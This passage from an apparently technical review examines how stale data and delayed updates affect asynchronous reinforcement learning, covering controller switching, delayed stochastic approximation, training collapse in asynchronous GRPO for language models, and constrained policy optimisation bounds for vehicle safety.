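Suppose that every version does stabilise every car. $J(K)$ is still the cost of driving with the same $K$ for ever, and a car that downloads new versions during a drive never does that. In the scalar example this does no harm, because every stable version shrinks the offset at each step. Two state variables are enough to change this. Let the state be the car's offset and its heading error, in suitable units, and let two versions produce the closed loops

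$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so either version brings the car back to the centreline if it stays in use. Now start at an offset of 1 with no heading error, and alternate, beginning with $M_2$. The state goes to (0.5, 2), (4.25, 1), (2.1, 9) and (19.1, 4.5). The product

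$$M_1M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}4.25 & 1\\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so every two steps the error grows about four and a half times. The first version turns heading error into offset before it removes it, and the second turns offset into heading error. Each switch comes just when the error has moved to where the next version amplifies it.

Averaging the two controllers does not help either. The closed loop $A-BK$ changes linearly with $K$, so averaging gives the closed loop $\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 1\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$, which has an eigenvalue of 1.5 and is therefore unstable on its own.

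Switching versions less often does help. If the car keeps each version for four steps, the error still grows, by 0.8% every eight steps. With five steps, it shrinks by about 60% every ten. At ten decisions a second, this car is stable if versions change no more than once every half second, and a fleet that changes versions only between drives avoids the problem. Alternatively, the designer can look for a single measure of error, called a common Lyapunov function, that every version reduces at every step. The order of the versions then no longer matters. If each version is stable on its own, each has such a function, but there may not be one that works for all of them.

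Even with $M_1$ alone, a car that starts on the centreline with a heading error of 1 reaches an offset of 2 after one step. If the offset is in metres, this exceeds the 1.8-metre limit, although the car later returns.

### Learning values from old information

Much of reinforcement learning estimates values first instead of adjusting a controller directly. The critic in A3C uses *temporal-difference learning*, which moves the estimate for a state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *Q-learning* does the same for state-action pairs, and assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest estimated value. Both are forms of *stochastic approximation*, which searches for the point where a noisy update is zero on average.

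Adibi, Dal Fabbro and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Delayed Updates*, analyse the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, g(\theta_{t-\tau_t}, o_{t-\tau_t}),$$

where $o$ is an observation and $g$ the update computed from it. They assume that the average update always pulls towards the solution with a strength of at least $\mu$, that $g$ changes at most $L$ times as fast as $\theta$, and that delays never exceed $\tau_{\max}$. Temporal-difference learning meets the first two conditions when the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, and so do some variants of Q-learning.

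Consecutive observations from a drive resemble each other, which makes the analysis harder than for ordinary delayed gradients. The *mixing time* $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ measures how many steps pass before an observation is nearly independent of where the drive started. For step sizes up to

$$\eta \le \frac{\mu}{C L^2 \max(\tau_{\text{mix}}, \tau_{\max})},$$

with $C$ a constant, the expected squared distance to the solution shrinks exponentially, down to a floor set by the noise. The limit falls as $1/\tau_{\max}$, not as the power $3/2$, and Adibi and colleagues show that no general bound can have a better dependence on delay. The proof also bounds the expected error at every single update, which is stronger than a bound on the average over training. And if the mixing time is 200 steps, a delay of 50 updates does not tighten the step-size limit at all, because the resemblance between observations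 already demands smaller steps.

One very late update forces small steps on all the others. To avoid this, Adibi and colleagues propose skipping an update if $\theta$ has moved by more than a set distance since the update's computation began. This is a better test than age, since an old update does no harm if the parameters have hardly changed. The step size can then be set without knowing the delays, and the convergence speed depends on the average delay instead of the maximum. However, the new bound multiplies the average delay by the mixing time, while the old bound used the larger of the mixing time and the maximum delay. With a mixing time of 50, an average delay of 10 and a maximum of 200, the new bound is slower (550 against 200, ignoring constants), but it is faster when the maximum delay is extreme.

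Q-learning with a table, which stores a separate number for every state and action, tolerates far more. General convergence proofs for it rest on asynchronous stochastic approximation, as *Convergence of Batch Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation With Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. Tsitsiklis gave such a proof in 1994, and it allows delays without any upper limit, provided that the learner keeps updating every entry and eventually stops using any given old value. Step sizes have to shrink at a suitable rate. The update is

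$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\big).$$

Suppose that every entry, current or old, is within $E$ of its correct value. Without noise, the new entry is then within $(1-\eta)E + \eta\gamma E$ of its correct value, which is less than $E$. Old information slows learning but cannot cause overshoot, because the entry being revised is up to date and only its target is old. The update that Adibi and colleagues study also uses the old estimate in place of the current one, so the same correction can be applied several times, as it was with the three cars.

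All these results concern value estimates, which can be accurate even when the policy is unsafe. For example, temporal-difference learning can converge to the correct value of a policy that drives a car off the road.

### When policy iteration goes round in circles

*Policy iteration* alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it by choosing, in each state, the action with the best estimated outcome. The asynchronous form does both one state at a time, in any order. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) states that asynchronous value iteration, which recomputes the best action at every update, is guaranteed to converge if every state is updated often enough. It adds that similar guarantees exist for asynchronous policy iteration. Those guarantees need extra conditions, for instance on the starting values. Williams and Baird published counterexamples in 1993 in which asynchronous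 policy iteration never converges.

Three states, X, Y and Z, are enough for a counterexample. Z leads to Y and Y leads to X, both at zero cost. From X, the policy can go to Z at zero cost or to Y at a cost of 1. A state's value is its estimated future cost, with a discount factor of 0.9, so lower is better. Repeating the cycle X, Z, Y incurs no cost, so the correct value of every state is 0. The process below starts from poor estimates and handles one state at a time.

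| Step | X | Y | Z | Policy in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.78 | 0 | 1.98 | – |
| 1. Improve X: Y looks like 1, Z like 1.78 | 1.78 | 0 | 1.98 | to Y |
| 2. Evaluate Z | 1.78 | 0 | 0 | to Y |
| 3. Evaluate Y | 1.78 | 1.60 | 0 | to Y |
| 4. Evaluate X | 2.44 | 1.60 | 0 | to Y |
| 5. Evaluate Y | 2.44 | 2.20 | 0 | to Y |
| 6. Improve X: Y looks like 2.98, Z like 0 | 2.44 | 2.20 | 0 | to Z |
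| 7. Evaluate X | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | to Z |
| 8. Evaluate Z | 0 | 2.20 | 1.98 | to Z |
| 9. Evaluate Y | 0 | 0 | 1.98 | to Z |
| 10. Evaluate X | 1.78 | 0 | 1.98 | to Z |

After step 10 the estimates are back where they began, so the cycle can repeat forever, even though each round updates every state. At step 4, the process evaluates a choice that looked good at step 1, but Y's estimate has changed since. Value iteration would have compared both actions again at that point and found the free one.

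The cause is the same as with the two controllers. Evaluating "to Y" for long enough would bring the estimates to that policy's true cost, and evaluating "to Z" would bring them to 0. Each process converges, but to a different target, and switching between them can keep the estimates moving for ever. Bertsekas and Yu repaired this around 2010 by giving all policies the same target. Alongside the value of each action, their method stores a best-known cost $V(s)$ for each state, and evaluates with whichever is lower:

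$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \text{cost} + \gamma \min\{V(s'),\ Q(s',\pi(s'))\}.$$

At the optimal values, the minimum equals the best cost whatever the policy $\pi$ is, so an outdated policy can slow the process but not change what it converges to. Counterexamples to related schemes still appear. *Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) presents one for a variant that learns from sampled returns and improves the policy before evaluation has finished.

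### Actor and critic together

A3C also improves its policy before it has finished evaluating the current one. Shen and colleagues handle this by making the critic learn faster than the actor. For a run of $T$ updates, they set the actor's step size to $T^{-3/5}$ and the critic's to $T^{-2/5}$. In a run of a million updates, the critic's step size is about 16 times the actor's, so the policy hardly changes while the critic adjusts to it.

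With a maximum delay of $\tau$, their bound on the average squared gradient is

$$O\big(T^{-2/5}\big) + O\big(\tau\,T^{-3/5}\big) + O\big(\tau^2\,T^{-4/5}\big) + \text{critic's error}.$$

The delay terms shrink faster than the first term as $T$ grows, so they become negligible once $T$ is large compared with $\tau^5$. For 16 workers and a delay of 15, that threshold is around 760,000 updates, up to a constant factor. Beyond it, $N$ workers need about the same total number of samples as one worker, and each handles $1/N$ of them.

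This linear speed-up is guaranteed only if every sample is drawn independently from the states that the policy visits in the long run. A car's samples are not independent, because each state depends on the one before it. For such data, the bound grows with the delay even in its leading term and shows no gain from extra workers. The speed-up was still roughly linear with realistic sampling in a small synthetic problem, so its absence from the bound may be a limitation of the proof.

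The average squared gradient is a poor guide to the worst version. Over a million updates, the average can be 0.01 even if the squared gradient is 100 at a hundred of them. The theorem also assumes stability, which a safety engineer would want it to prove for a controller. Under every policy, the states must settle into a stable long-run pattern. The scalar vehicle at $k=3.40$ violates this assumption because its offset grows without limit. Rewards must also be bounded, so the penalty is limited however far a car swings from its lane.

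Shen and colleagues also prove that A3C approaches the best achievable return if the problem has finitely many states and actions and the critic can represent every value exactly. Without these conditions, the policy may settle at any point where the gradient is zero.

### Unlimited delay and neural-network policies

A car that loses its signal for a week can exceed any fixed bound on delay. In the delayed quadratic, no fixed step size is safe for every constant delay. *Asynchronous Federated Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Updates* proves convergence without limiting the largest delay. Its method, AFedPG, relies on the average delay, which cannot exceed the number of agents $N$ because each update makes at most $N$ unfinished gradients one update older.

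AFedPG keeps a running direction $d$, a weighted average of past gradients in which the newest has weight $\alpha$. The server moves the parameters a distance $\eta$ in that direction, regardless of the length of $d$. In the scalar example, gradients of $-12$ and $-15$ moved $k$ from 0.65 to 3.40. With steps of fixed length 0.1, two updates could have moved it only to 0.85.

The older gradients in the average still belong to older parameters. To compensate, agents do not gather data with the current policy $\theta_k$ but with one further along:

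$$\tilde\theta_k = \theta_k + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}(\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}).$$

If a parameter moves from 1.00 to 1.02 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent uses 1.20. The weighted average of the old and new points is $0.9\times1.00 + 0.1\times1.20 = 1.02$, so to first order, the same weighted average of their gradients equals the gradient at the current policy. In the MuJoCo experiments, performance was unsatisfactory without this lookahead. Its drawback on a real vehicle is that the car would drive with a policy nine steps beyond the one the convergence theorem describes.

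The theorem bounds the expected gap between the final policy's return and the best possible return. The number of updates it requires grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-7.5}$. For the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, this is $10^{15}$ before any constants, whereas the experiments ran for between 1,000 and 15,000 updates. An engineer can use such a bound to see how the required number of updates scales, but not to decide when to stop training.

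The experiments also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows only finitely many actions, but the simulated robots have continuous ones. It also requires that every small change in the parameters changes the policy at a minimum rate. The robots' policies violate this requirement because they were neural networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In such a network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged. The theorem of Shen and colleagues allows a fairly general policy, as long as its probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, but it assumes that the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features, not a network.

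## What happens when the training data come from an older policy?

In the IMPALA design, the gradients are current, but the driving data come from an older policy, the behaviour policy $\beta$, which chose the actions and so determined which states the car reached. A gradient that combines the current policy $\pi$ with driving data from $\beta$ is generally not the correct gradient for either policy.

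### Reweighting old experience

The standard correction for the actions is the *importance ratio*,

$$w(s,a) = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}.$$

Suppose the old policy steered left or right with probability 0.5 each on one stretch of road, and the current policy steers right with probability 0.8. Each right turn in the data then gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each left turn gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average over the old data equals the average the current policy would produce in that state.

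Correcting for the states is harder. The car's state depends on all its earlier actions, so the weight of a state is the product of the ratios of those actions. If the car faces the same choice at every step, the average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.36 per step. After 50 steps, or five seconds of driving, it reaches about 4.7 million. A few drives with very large weights dominate the estimate, so practical methods cap the ratios or leave the states uncorrected.

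IMPALA's V-trace caps them. Its training target for the critic's value of a state $s_0$ is

$$v(s_0) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{i<t} c_i\Big)\,\rho_t\,\big(r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big),$$

with $\rho_t=\min(\bar\rho, w_t)$ and $c_i=\min(\bar c, w_i)$. The last bracket measures how much better a step went than the critic $V$ expected. The product of the $c_i$ reduces the influence of later steps that the current policy would probably not have reached.

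The cap $\bar c$ changes only how fast the critic learns, while $\bar\rho$ changes the values it converges to. With $\bar\rho=1$, these are the values of a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to the smaller of $\beta$ and $\pi$. In the example, the smaller probabilities are 0.5 for right and 0.2 for left, so the critic evaluates a policy that steers right 71% of the time, which is neither $\beta$ nor $\pi$. In experiments by Honari and colleagues, a cap of 1 still gave better results overall than higher caps.

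*Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, limits the policy update instead. For each action in the data, it maximises

$$\min\big(w\,A,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clip restricts $w$ to the range between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is usually around 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, its gradient vanishes once the ratio exceeds 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it vanishes below 0.8. With fresh data every ratio starts at 1, so a policy that steers right with probability 0.5 gets no further encouragement from those samples beyond 0.6.

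With old data, the ratio may be outside the range before the learner makes its first update. At a ratio of 1.6, a right turn that went well contributes no gradient, while one that went badly contributes a gradient that moves the ratio back towards 1. Samples outside the range can therefore only move the learner back towards the older policy.

Clipping does not keep the policy itself within the range because, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale but Stable*, it affects only the gradients of actions that occur in the data. Other actions remain unconstrained, and because all actions share the same network, an update for one can change the probability of another.

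### Backward and forward lag

The more the two policies differ, the less the data can be trusted. We measure the difference in each state by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the policies' action probabilities. In the steering example, this distance is 0.3. Let $\bar D(\beta,\pi)$ be the average distance over the states that $\beta$ visits.

The bound on policy improvement starts from an exact identity:

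$$J(\pi)-J(\beta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_\beta(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in each state. Adding up the advantages $A_\beta$ along $\pi$'s drives gives the total difference in return. However, the learner has no data from $d^\pi$. If it substitutes $d^\beta$, the error is at most the difference between the two state distributions times $m_\pi$, the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that $\pi$ has in any state. The state distributions differ by at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\bar D(\beta,\pi)$, because one changed action can put the car on a different path for the rest of the drive. With $G(\pi)$ for the average of $A_\beta$ over $\beta$'s states and $\pi$'s actions, this gives

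$$J(\pi)-J(\beta)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[G(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,m_\pi\,\bar D(\beta,\pi)\Big].$$

Achiam and colleagues proved this inequality in 2017, along with a matching upper bound. An asynchronous learner, though, starts its update from $\pi_0$, which already differs from $\beta$. Honari and colleagues therefore apply the lower bound to the new policy $\pi$ and the upper bound to $\pi_0$, and subtract:

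$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[G(\pi)-G(\pi_0)-\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\underbrace{m_\pi\bar D(\beta,\pi)}_{\text{forward}}+\underbrace{m_{\pi_0}\bar D(\beta,\pi_0)}_{\text{backward}}\big)\Big].$$

Smaller or fewer updates keep the forward term small, but they cannot reduce the backward term or $G(\pi_0)$, which Honari and colleagues also count as backward lag. If the learner makes no update, the return does not change, but the bound is still negative.

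Honari and colleagues improve the bound by measuring advantages relative to $\pi_0$ instead of $\beta$:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\beta,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big]-\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,m'_\pi\,\bar D(\beta,\pi)\Big].$$

$m'_\pi$ is the largest average advantage under the new definition. Everything in the bracket is zero when $\pi=\pi_0$, so their conclusion that the backward lag has disappeared holds only for a policy that stays still. Once the policy moves, $m'_\pi$ becomes positive and multiplies the full distance from $\beta$, including the part that existed before the update.

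This makes the guarantee very demanding. The first term in the bracket is an average over states and cannot exceed $m'_\pi$, which is a maximum. The bound can therefore be positive only if

$$\bar D(\beta,\pi)<\frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma},$$

which is about 0.005 for $\gamma=0.99$. In the two-action example, the probability of steering right could move from 50% to 50.5%. The inequality explains why policy lag is harmful, and with costs in place of rewards it also limits how much a safety cost can rise, but at realistic distances it doesn't certify that an update is an improvement.

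### VACO

Total Variation-based Advantage aligned Constrained policy Optimization, or VACO, is the method that Honari and colleagues derive from the second bound. It has two parts:

- *Advantage realignment* uses V-trace to estimate the advantages of $\pi_0$ from the old data. VACO does this once per batch, whereas IMPALA recomputes its estimates as the policy changes.
- *Filtering* limits the distance from the data. If the estimated $\bar D(\beta,\pi)$ in a small batch exceeds a threshold, VACO drops the samples whose gradients would increase it. These are actions with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1.

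PPO would learn nothing from a successful right turn with a ratio of 1.6, but VACO still learns from it as long as the average distance stays below the threshold. In the robot experiments, that threshold was 0.1, about twenty times the largest distance at which the bound can guarantee an improvement.

An average of 0.1 also allows large changes in some states. A policy could behave completely differently in one state out of ten and the same everywhere else, and those states might be the icy bends. The distance can also be small when a rare action becomes much more common. If the probability of full-lock steering rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per step, the total variation distance is only 0.009, but at ten steps a second the car now does it every ten seconds on average instead of every hundred.

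Honari and colleagues simulated asynchrony to test the method under controlled lag. They stored past policies in a buffer and assigned each actor a random one, so a larger buffer meant older data on average. They trained on five MuJoCo robot tasks with five buffer sizes, using ten random seeds and 100 million steps per run. Each batch came from 500 simulated environments with 1,000 steps each, so a run had 200 batches. The learner took 320 gradient steps per batch (ten passes over 32 parts), so even a policy one version old was 320 steps behind.

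More lag lowered the scores of every method tested: VACO, IMPALA, PPO with and without an extra penalty on policy change, and a PPO variant called Simple Policy Optimization. VACO performed best under lag, in both final score and speed of learning. It performed worse on average without advantage realignment. Filtering kept the average distance about the same across all tasks and buffer sizes. PPO's distance was smaller, but its clip range predicted that distance poorly.

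This is the most relevant evidence here for controllers, but it covers only returns. Each score is a return rescaled between the lowest and highest that any method achieved on the task, so we can use the scores to rank the methods but not to tell how often a robot fell. The random assignment also avoids a problem in real fleets, where the oldest data tend to come from the same few machines.

### When training collapses

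The most controlled measurements of collapse come from training language models to solve mathematics problems. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which applies PPO's clipping without a critic. The model writes several answers to each question, and an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one $-0.58$.

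Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and changed only two settings. One was the step size $\eta$, which stayed constant during a run. The other was the synchronisation interval $S$, the number of updates between two deliveries of the current policy to the machines that write the answers. Within each interval, the policy lag rises from 0 to $S-1$ and then starts again. Song and colleagues counted a run as collapsed when the average reward dropped abruptly and severely. Both models collapsed after the same numbers of updates:

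| Interval S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

All runs were stable when $S\eta$ was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Song and colleagues conclude that the largest stable step size falls roughly as $1/S$. This scaling has the same form as the $1/\tau$ limit for delayed gradients, although here the gradients are current and only the data are old.

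The exponent is less certain than it appears from the table. Further runs with the larger model at $S=32$ were stable at $\eta=8\times10^{-8}$, so the largest stable step at that interval is between $8\times10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. At $S=8$ it is between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$. Making the interval four times as long therefore reduced the largest stable step by a factor between 2 and about 6. A factor of 4 would match $1/S$ exactly, but the data fit any exponent from 0.5 to 1.3.

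In each column of the table, all the runs that collapsed did so after the same number of updates. This number is inversely proportional to the step size $\eta$, and the product of the two is always $3.2\times10^{-5}$. The interval appears to determine whether a run collapses, and the step size appears to determine when it does. These counts are approximate because a collapse is only visible once the machines receive a new version. At $S=32$ and $\eta=10^{-6}$, the first new version had already collapsed.

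Because of this second law, a long run of improvement does not show that training is stable. Suppose an engineer sees a collapse after 160 updates at $S=32$, halves the step size to $10^{-7}$, and stops after 200 updates with rewards still rising. The run would have collapsed after 320 updates, so the engineer could wrongly conclude that the smaller step had fixed the problem. Reducing the step size a little further, to $8\times10^{-8}$, did prevent collapse. If it had only delayed collapse, the run should have failed after about 400 updates, but it was still stable after about 1,400.

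Random variation does not explain the pattern. At each step size, the larger Llama model collapsed at the same synchronisation with all three seeds at $S=32$. But the product of step size and updates before collapse does change with the model and data. It doubled to $6.4\times10^{-5}$ for Qwen3-8B, which was trained on a different set of problems at $S=16$ and collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three larger step sizes. An engineer would have to measure the product again for every new system.

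Song and colleagues prove that, under local smoothness assumptions, the error that old data add to the gradient is at most a constant times $S\eta$. The rest of their explanation is an unproven model of how that error might make the policy collapse. If the error points in the direction the parameters have recently moved, it reinforces that movement. If the reinforcement is strong enough, the movement sustains itself from one interval to the next. Their optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size, so the parameters then move at a nearly constant speed per unit of step size. After a certain distance, the old data are no longer useful for updating the policy, and it collapses. This would account for both laws, but Song and colleagues have not measured the movement itself.

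### Gradient alignment as a warning

If collapse comes from repeated movement in one direction, successive gradients should reveal it. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, measured the cosine of the angle between consecutive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with data 0, 8, 16 and 32 updates old:

| Staleness | Collapse | Cosine |
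|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | stays near zero |
| 8 | around step 220 | spikes around step 180 |
| 16 | around step 150 | rises from around step 80 |
| 32 | around step 130 | swings widely |

In this experiment, older data made collapse happen sooner, whereas in the Llama experiments the time to collapse did not depend on the interval. The step size was $10^{-6}$, at which the Llama models had collapsed after 32 updates. The two experiments differ in model, sampling settings and how they produce staleness, and no one has isolated which of these differences matters. The model of Song and colleagues allows the time to collapse to depend on the interval if the drift has not reached its full speed. Their second law may therefore hold only well inside the unstable region.

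Gradient Alignment Control (GAC) intervenes when the cosine between the current and previous gradients leaves the range that is normal for fresh data. If the absolute value of the cosine is at most 0.05, GAC leaves the update alone. If it is between 0.05 and 0.3, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one, keeping a quarter of that part at 0.2, for example. If it is 0.3 or more, GAC skips the update.

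Xu and colleagues tested GAC on four models and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. At a staleness of 16, GAC came within half a percentage point of synchronous training for every model. Qwen3-8B, for example, reached 53.8% with synchronous training, 53.7% with GAC and 48.0% with uncorrected old data. Without correction, the four models lost 3.5 to 7.4 points. GAC also prevented collapse at a staleness of 32.

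The cosine is less dependable as a warning signal. In the Llama run at $S=32$ and $\eta=10^{-7}$, just beyond the stable region, Song and colleagues saw it fall to about 0.05 after the initial learning phase and rise again only shortly before collapse. The same happened with all three seeds. GAC would not have intervened during much of such a run, and no experiment has shown whether it would have acted in time once the cosine rose.

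### A clip radius that adapts to staleness

*Stale but Stable* changes PPO's clip radius but not the gradient's direction. Within a batch, most tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) have ratios close to 1, but a few have ratios far from it. If all tokens share the same radius, a small one slows learning and a large one lets those few tokens harm training.

The Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region, or SAT, therefore shrinks the radius only for the tokens with the largest mismatch. It takes the absolute logarithm of each ratio, $|\log w|$, and finds the level $q$ that 90% of the batch does not exceed. For tokens above this level, it multiplies the radius by

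$$\frac{1}{1+(|\log w|/q)^2}.$$

Suppose $q=0.1$ and a token has $\log w=0.15$, which is a ratio of 1.16. PPO with a clipping radius of 0.2 would let a positive advantage raise this ratio to 1.2. SAT multiplies the radius by 0.31, which lowers the upper limit to 1.06, so the token contributes no gradient to raise the ratio further. The lower limit stays at 0.8, and gradients that bring the ratio back towards 1 are unaffected.

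SAT uses the ratio because the mismatch doesn't depend only on the number of updates. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities even with identical parameters, for instance because they round numbers differently. A car that drives with a compressed copy of its policy could have the same problem.

Yang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, sending the current policy to the generating software either after every update or after every eight. At the longer interval, GRPO and a variant called GSPO, both with a fixed radius, collapsed after more than 420 steps. In one of these runs, accuracy peaked at about 34% and then fell to 14%. The best combination used GSPO, SAT and routing replay, a technique that makes the trainer activate the same parts of the network as the generating software. On AIME24, a mathematics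 test, it scored 35.8% at the short interval and 34.8% at the long one. Without SAT, it scored 34.0% and 33.1%, so SAT's adaptive radius contributed less than two points. All four scores come from the best checkpoint of each run.

SAT also has no absolute scale, because it recomputes $q$ for every batch. At most a tenth of the tokens therefore get a smaller radius, whether the data are nearly fresh or uniformly old.

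### From language models to continuous control

The proven part of the collapse analysis is the part most likely to apply to controllers. It depends on smoothness and on how far the parameters move between synchronisations, neither of which is specific to language. PPO's clipping and Adam-type optimisers are also common in robot training. But the constants will differ, and there are several difficulties in applying the methods to control.

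Many controllers add random variation for exploration by drawing a continuous command, such as a steering angle, from a normal distribution. If an update shifts the average angle by 0.5 degrees and the standard deviation is 2 degrees, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is 0.10. If the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.5 degrees later in training, the same shift gives a distance of 0.38. Data of the same age can therefore become much less reliable as the policy's random variation shrinks. A policy with no random variation, like that of the lane-following car, has no usable importance ratio.

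Mathematics questions also come from a fixed list, so a model still receives the same questions when it gets worse. But when a driving policy gets worse, it takes the car into situations that are rare or absent in the old data, and ratios for individual actions don't correct for this.

GAC's thresholds are designed for networks with very many parameters and noisy gradients, where perpendicular gradients are normal. In the vehicle with the single parameter $k$, any two nonzero gradients have a cosine of 1 or $-1$, so GAC would skip every update after the first and never learn to steer. A small controller, or one with precise gradients, would need different thresholds.

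None of the experiments on the collapse laws, GAC or SAT involved a robot or a vehicle, even in simulation. The MuJoCo experiments varied the age of the data but used only one step-size schedule, so we cannot tell from them whether the product $S\eta$ determines when training becomes unstable in those tasks. Repeating them with a grid of intervals and step sizes, and running them well past the expected time of collapse, would test both laws in simulation. The test would be dangerous in a real fleet because Song and colleagues detect a collapse from the rewards that the collapsed policy earns, so every car that had downloaded the policy would already be driving with it when the collapse was detected.

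## Do safety constraints still hold when the data are stale?

To keep a policy's expected cost within its limit, the learner has to predict the new policy's cost from recorded drives before each update, because no car has driven with that policy yet. If an older policy produced the recordings, the prediction gets worse, and an update that looks safe may break the limit. The two main ways to enforce the limit are trust-region updates, which keep each new policy close to the one that produced the data, and Lagrange multipliers, which penalize cost in the training objective and adjust the weight of that penalty during training.

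### Trust-region updates

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, is the trust-region method of Achiam and colleagues. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy $\pi_k$ drives, and the learner records states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. From these records, the learner estimates the policy's total cost $J_C(\pi_k)$ and the gradients of return and cost.
3. It looks for the parameter change that raises the predicted return most, while the predicted cost stays at or below the limit $d$ and the new policy stays within a radius $\delta$ of $\pi_k$.
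4. If no change within the radius meets the limit, it takes a step that only reduces cost.
5. It shortens the step until the recorded data satisfy both conditions, because step 3 relies on straight-line approximations.

The radius limits the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two policies differ, to $\delta$, so the average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) uses the same approximations and notes that they hold for small steps.

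The new policy's true cost can exceed the prediction. Achiam and colleagues bound the excess with the cost version of their inequality for returns:

$$J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^C_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,m_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D(\pi_k,\pi).$$

$A^C$ is the advantage computed from costs instead of rewards, and $m_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The first two terms on the right are the predicted cost, which CPO keeps at or below $d$. The last term is the slack, the amount by which the true cost may exceed the limit.

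With a discount factor of 0.99, $m_C = 0.1$ and a distance of 0.01, the slack is

$$\frac{2\times0.99\times0.1}{0.01^2}\times 0.01 = 19.8.$$

With a limit of 25, which benchmarks often use, the guarantee allows a cost of up to 44.8. This figure only gives a sense of scale, because benchmarks apply the limit to the average cost per episode, while the bound applies to discounted cost.

A distance of 0.01 is also very small, corresponding to a radius of $\delta = 0.0002$. At $\delta = 0.01$, the slack is 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that accounts for the slack and is guaranteed to respect the limit, but they expected its steps to be too small and left the slack out of CPO. In their simulated robot tasks, CPO still kept costs close to the limit, so the worst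 case is much worse than what they observed, at least with fresh data.

### An older policy in the bound

CPO's predictions rely on samples from $\pi_k$ alone, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* points out. At $\pi_k$ itself, the predicted return and its gradient are exact, apart from sampling error. An asynchronous learner has samples from the behaviour policy $\beta$ instead. Achiam and colleagues do not write out this case, but their inequality holds for any two policies, so $\beta$ can take the place of $\pi_k$:

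$$J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\beta)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\beta},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^C_{\beta}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,m_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D(\beta,\pi).$$

The baseline is now the old policy's cost, and the distance runs from the old policy to the new one. With $\pi_0$ for the policy at the start of the update,

$$\bar D(\beta,\pi)\le \bar D(\beta,\pi_0)+\bar D(\pi_0,\pi),$$

which is the backward lag plus the forward lag, both measured in the states that $\beta$ visits. Suppose each is 0.01. The total distance can then reach 0.02, which doubles the slack to 39.6, more than the entire limit of 25. Even without an update, the bound leaves a slack of 19.8 for the policy already in use.

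This calculation keeps $m_C$ at 0.1, but $m_C$ would probably grow too, because a policy further from $\beta$ can choose actions with larger cost advantages. If $m_C$ also doubled, the slack would be 79.2.

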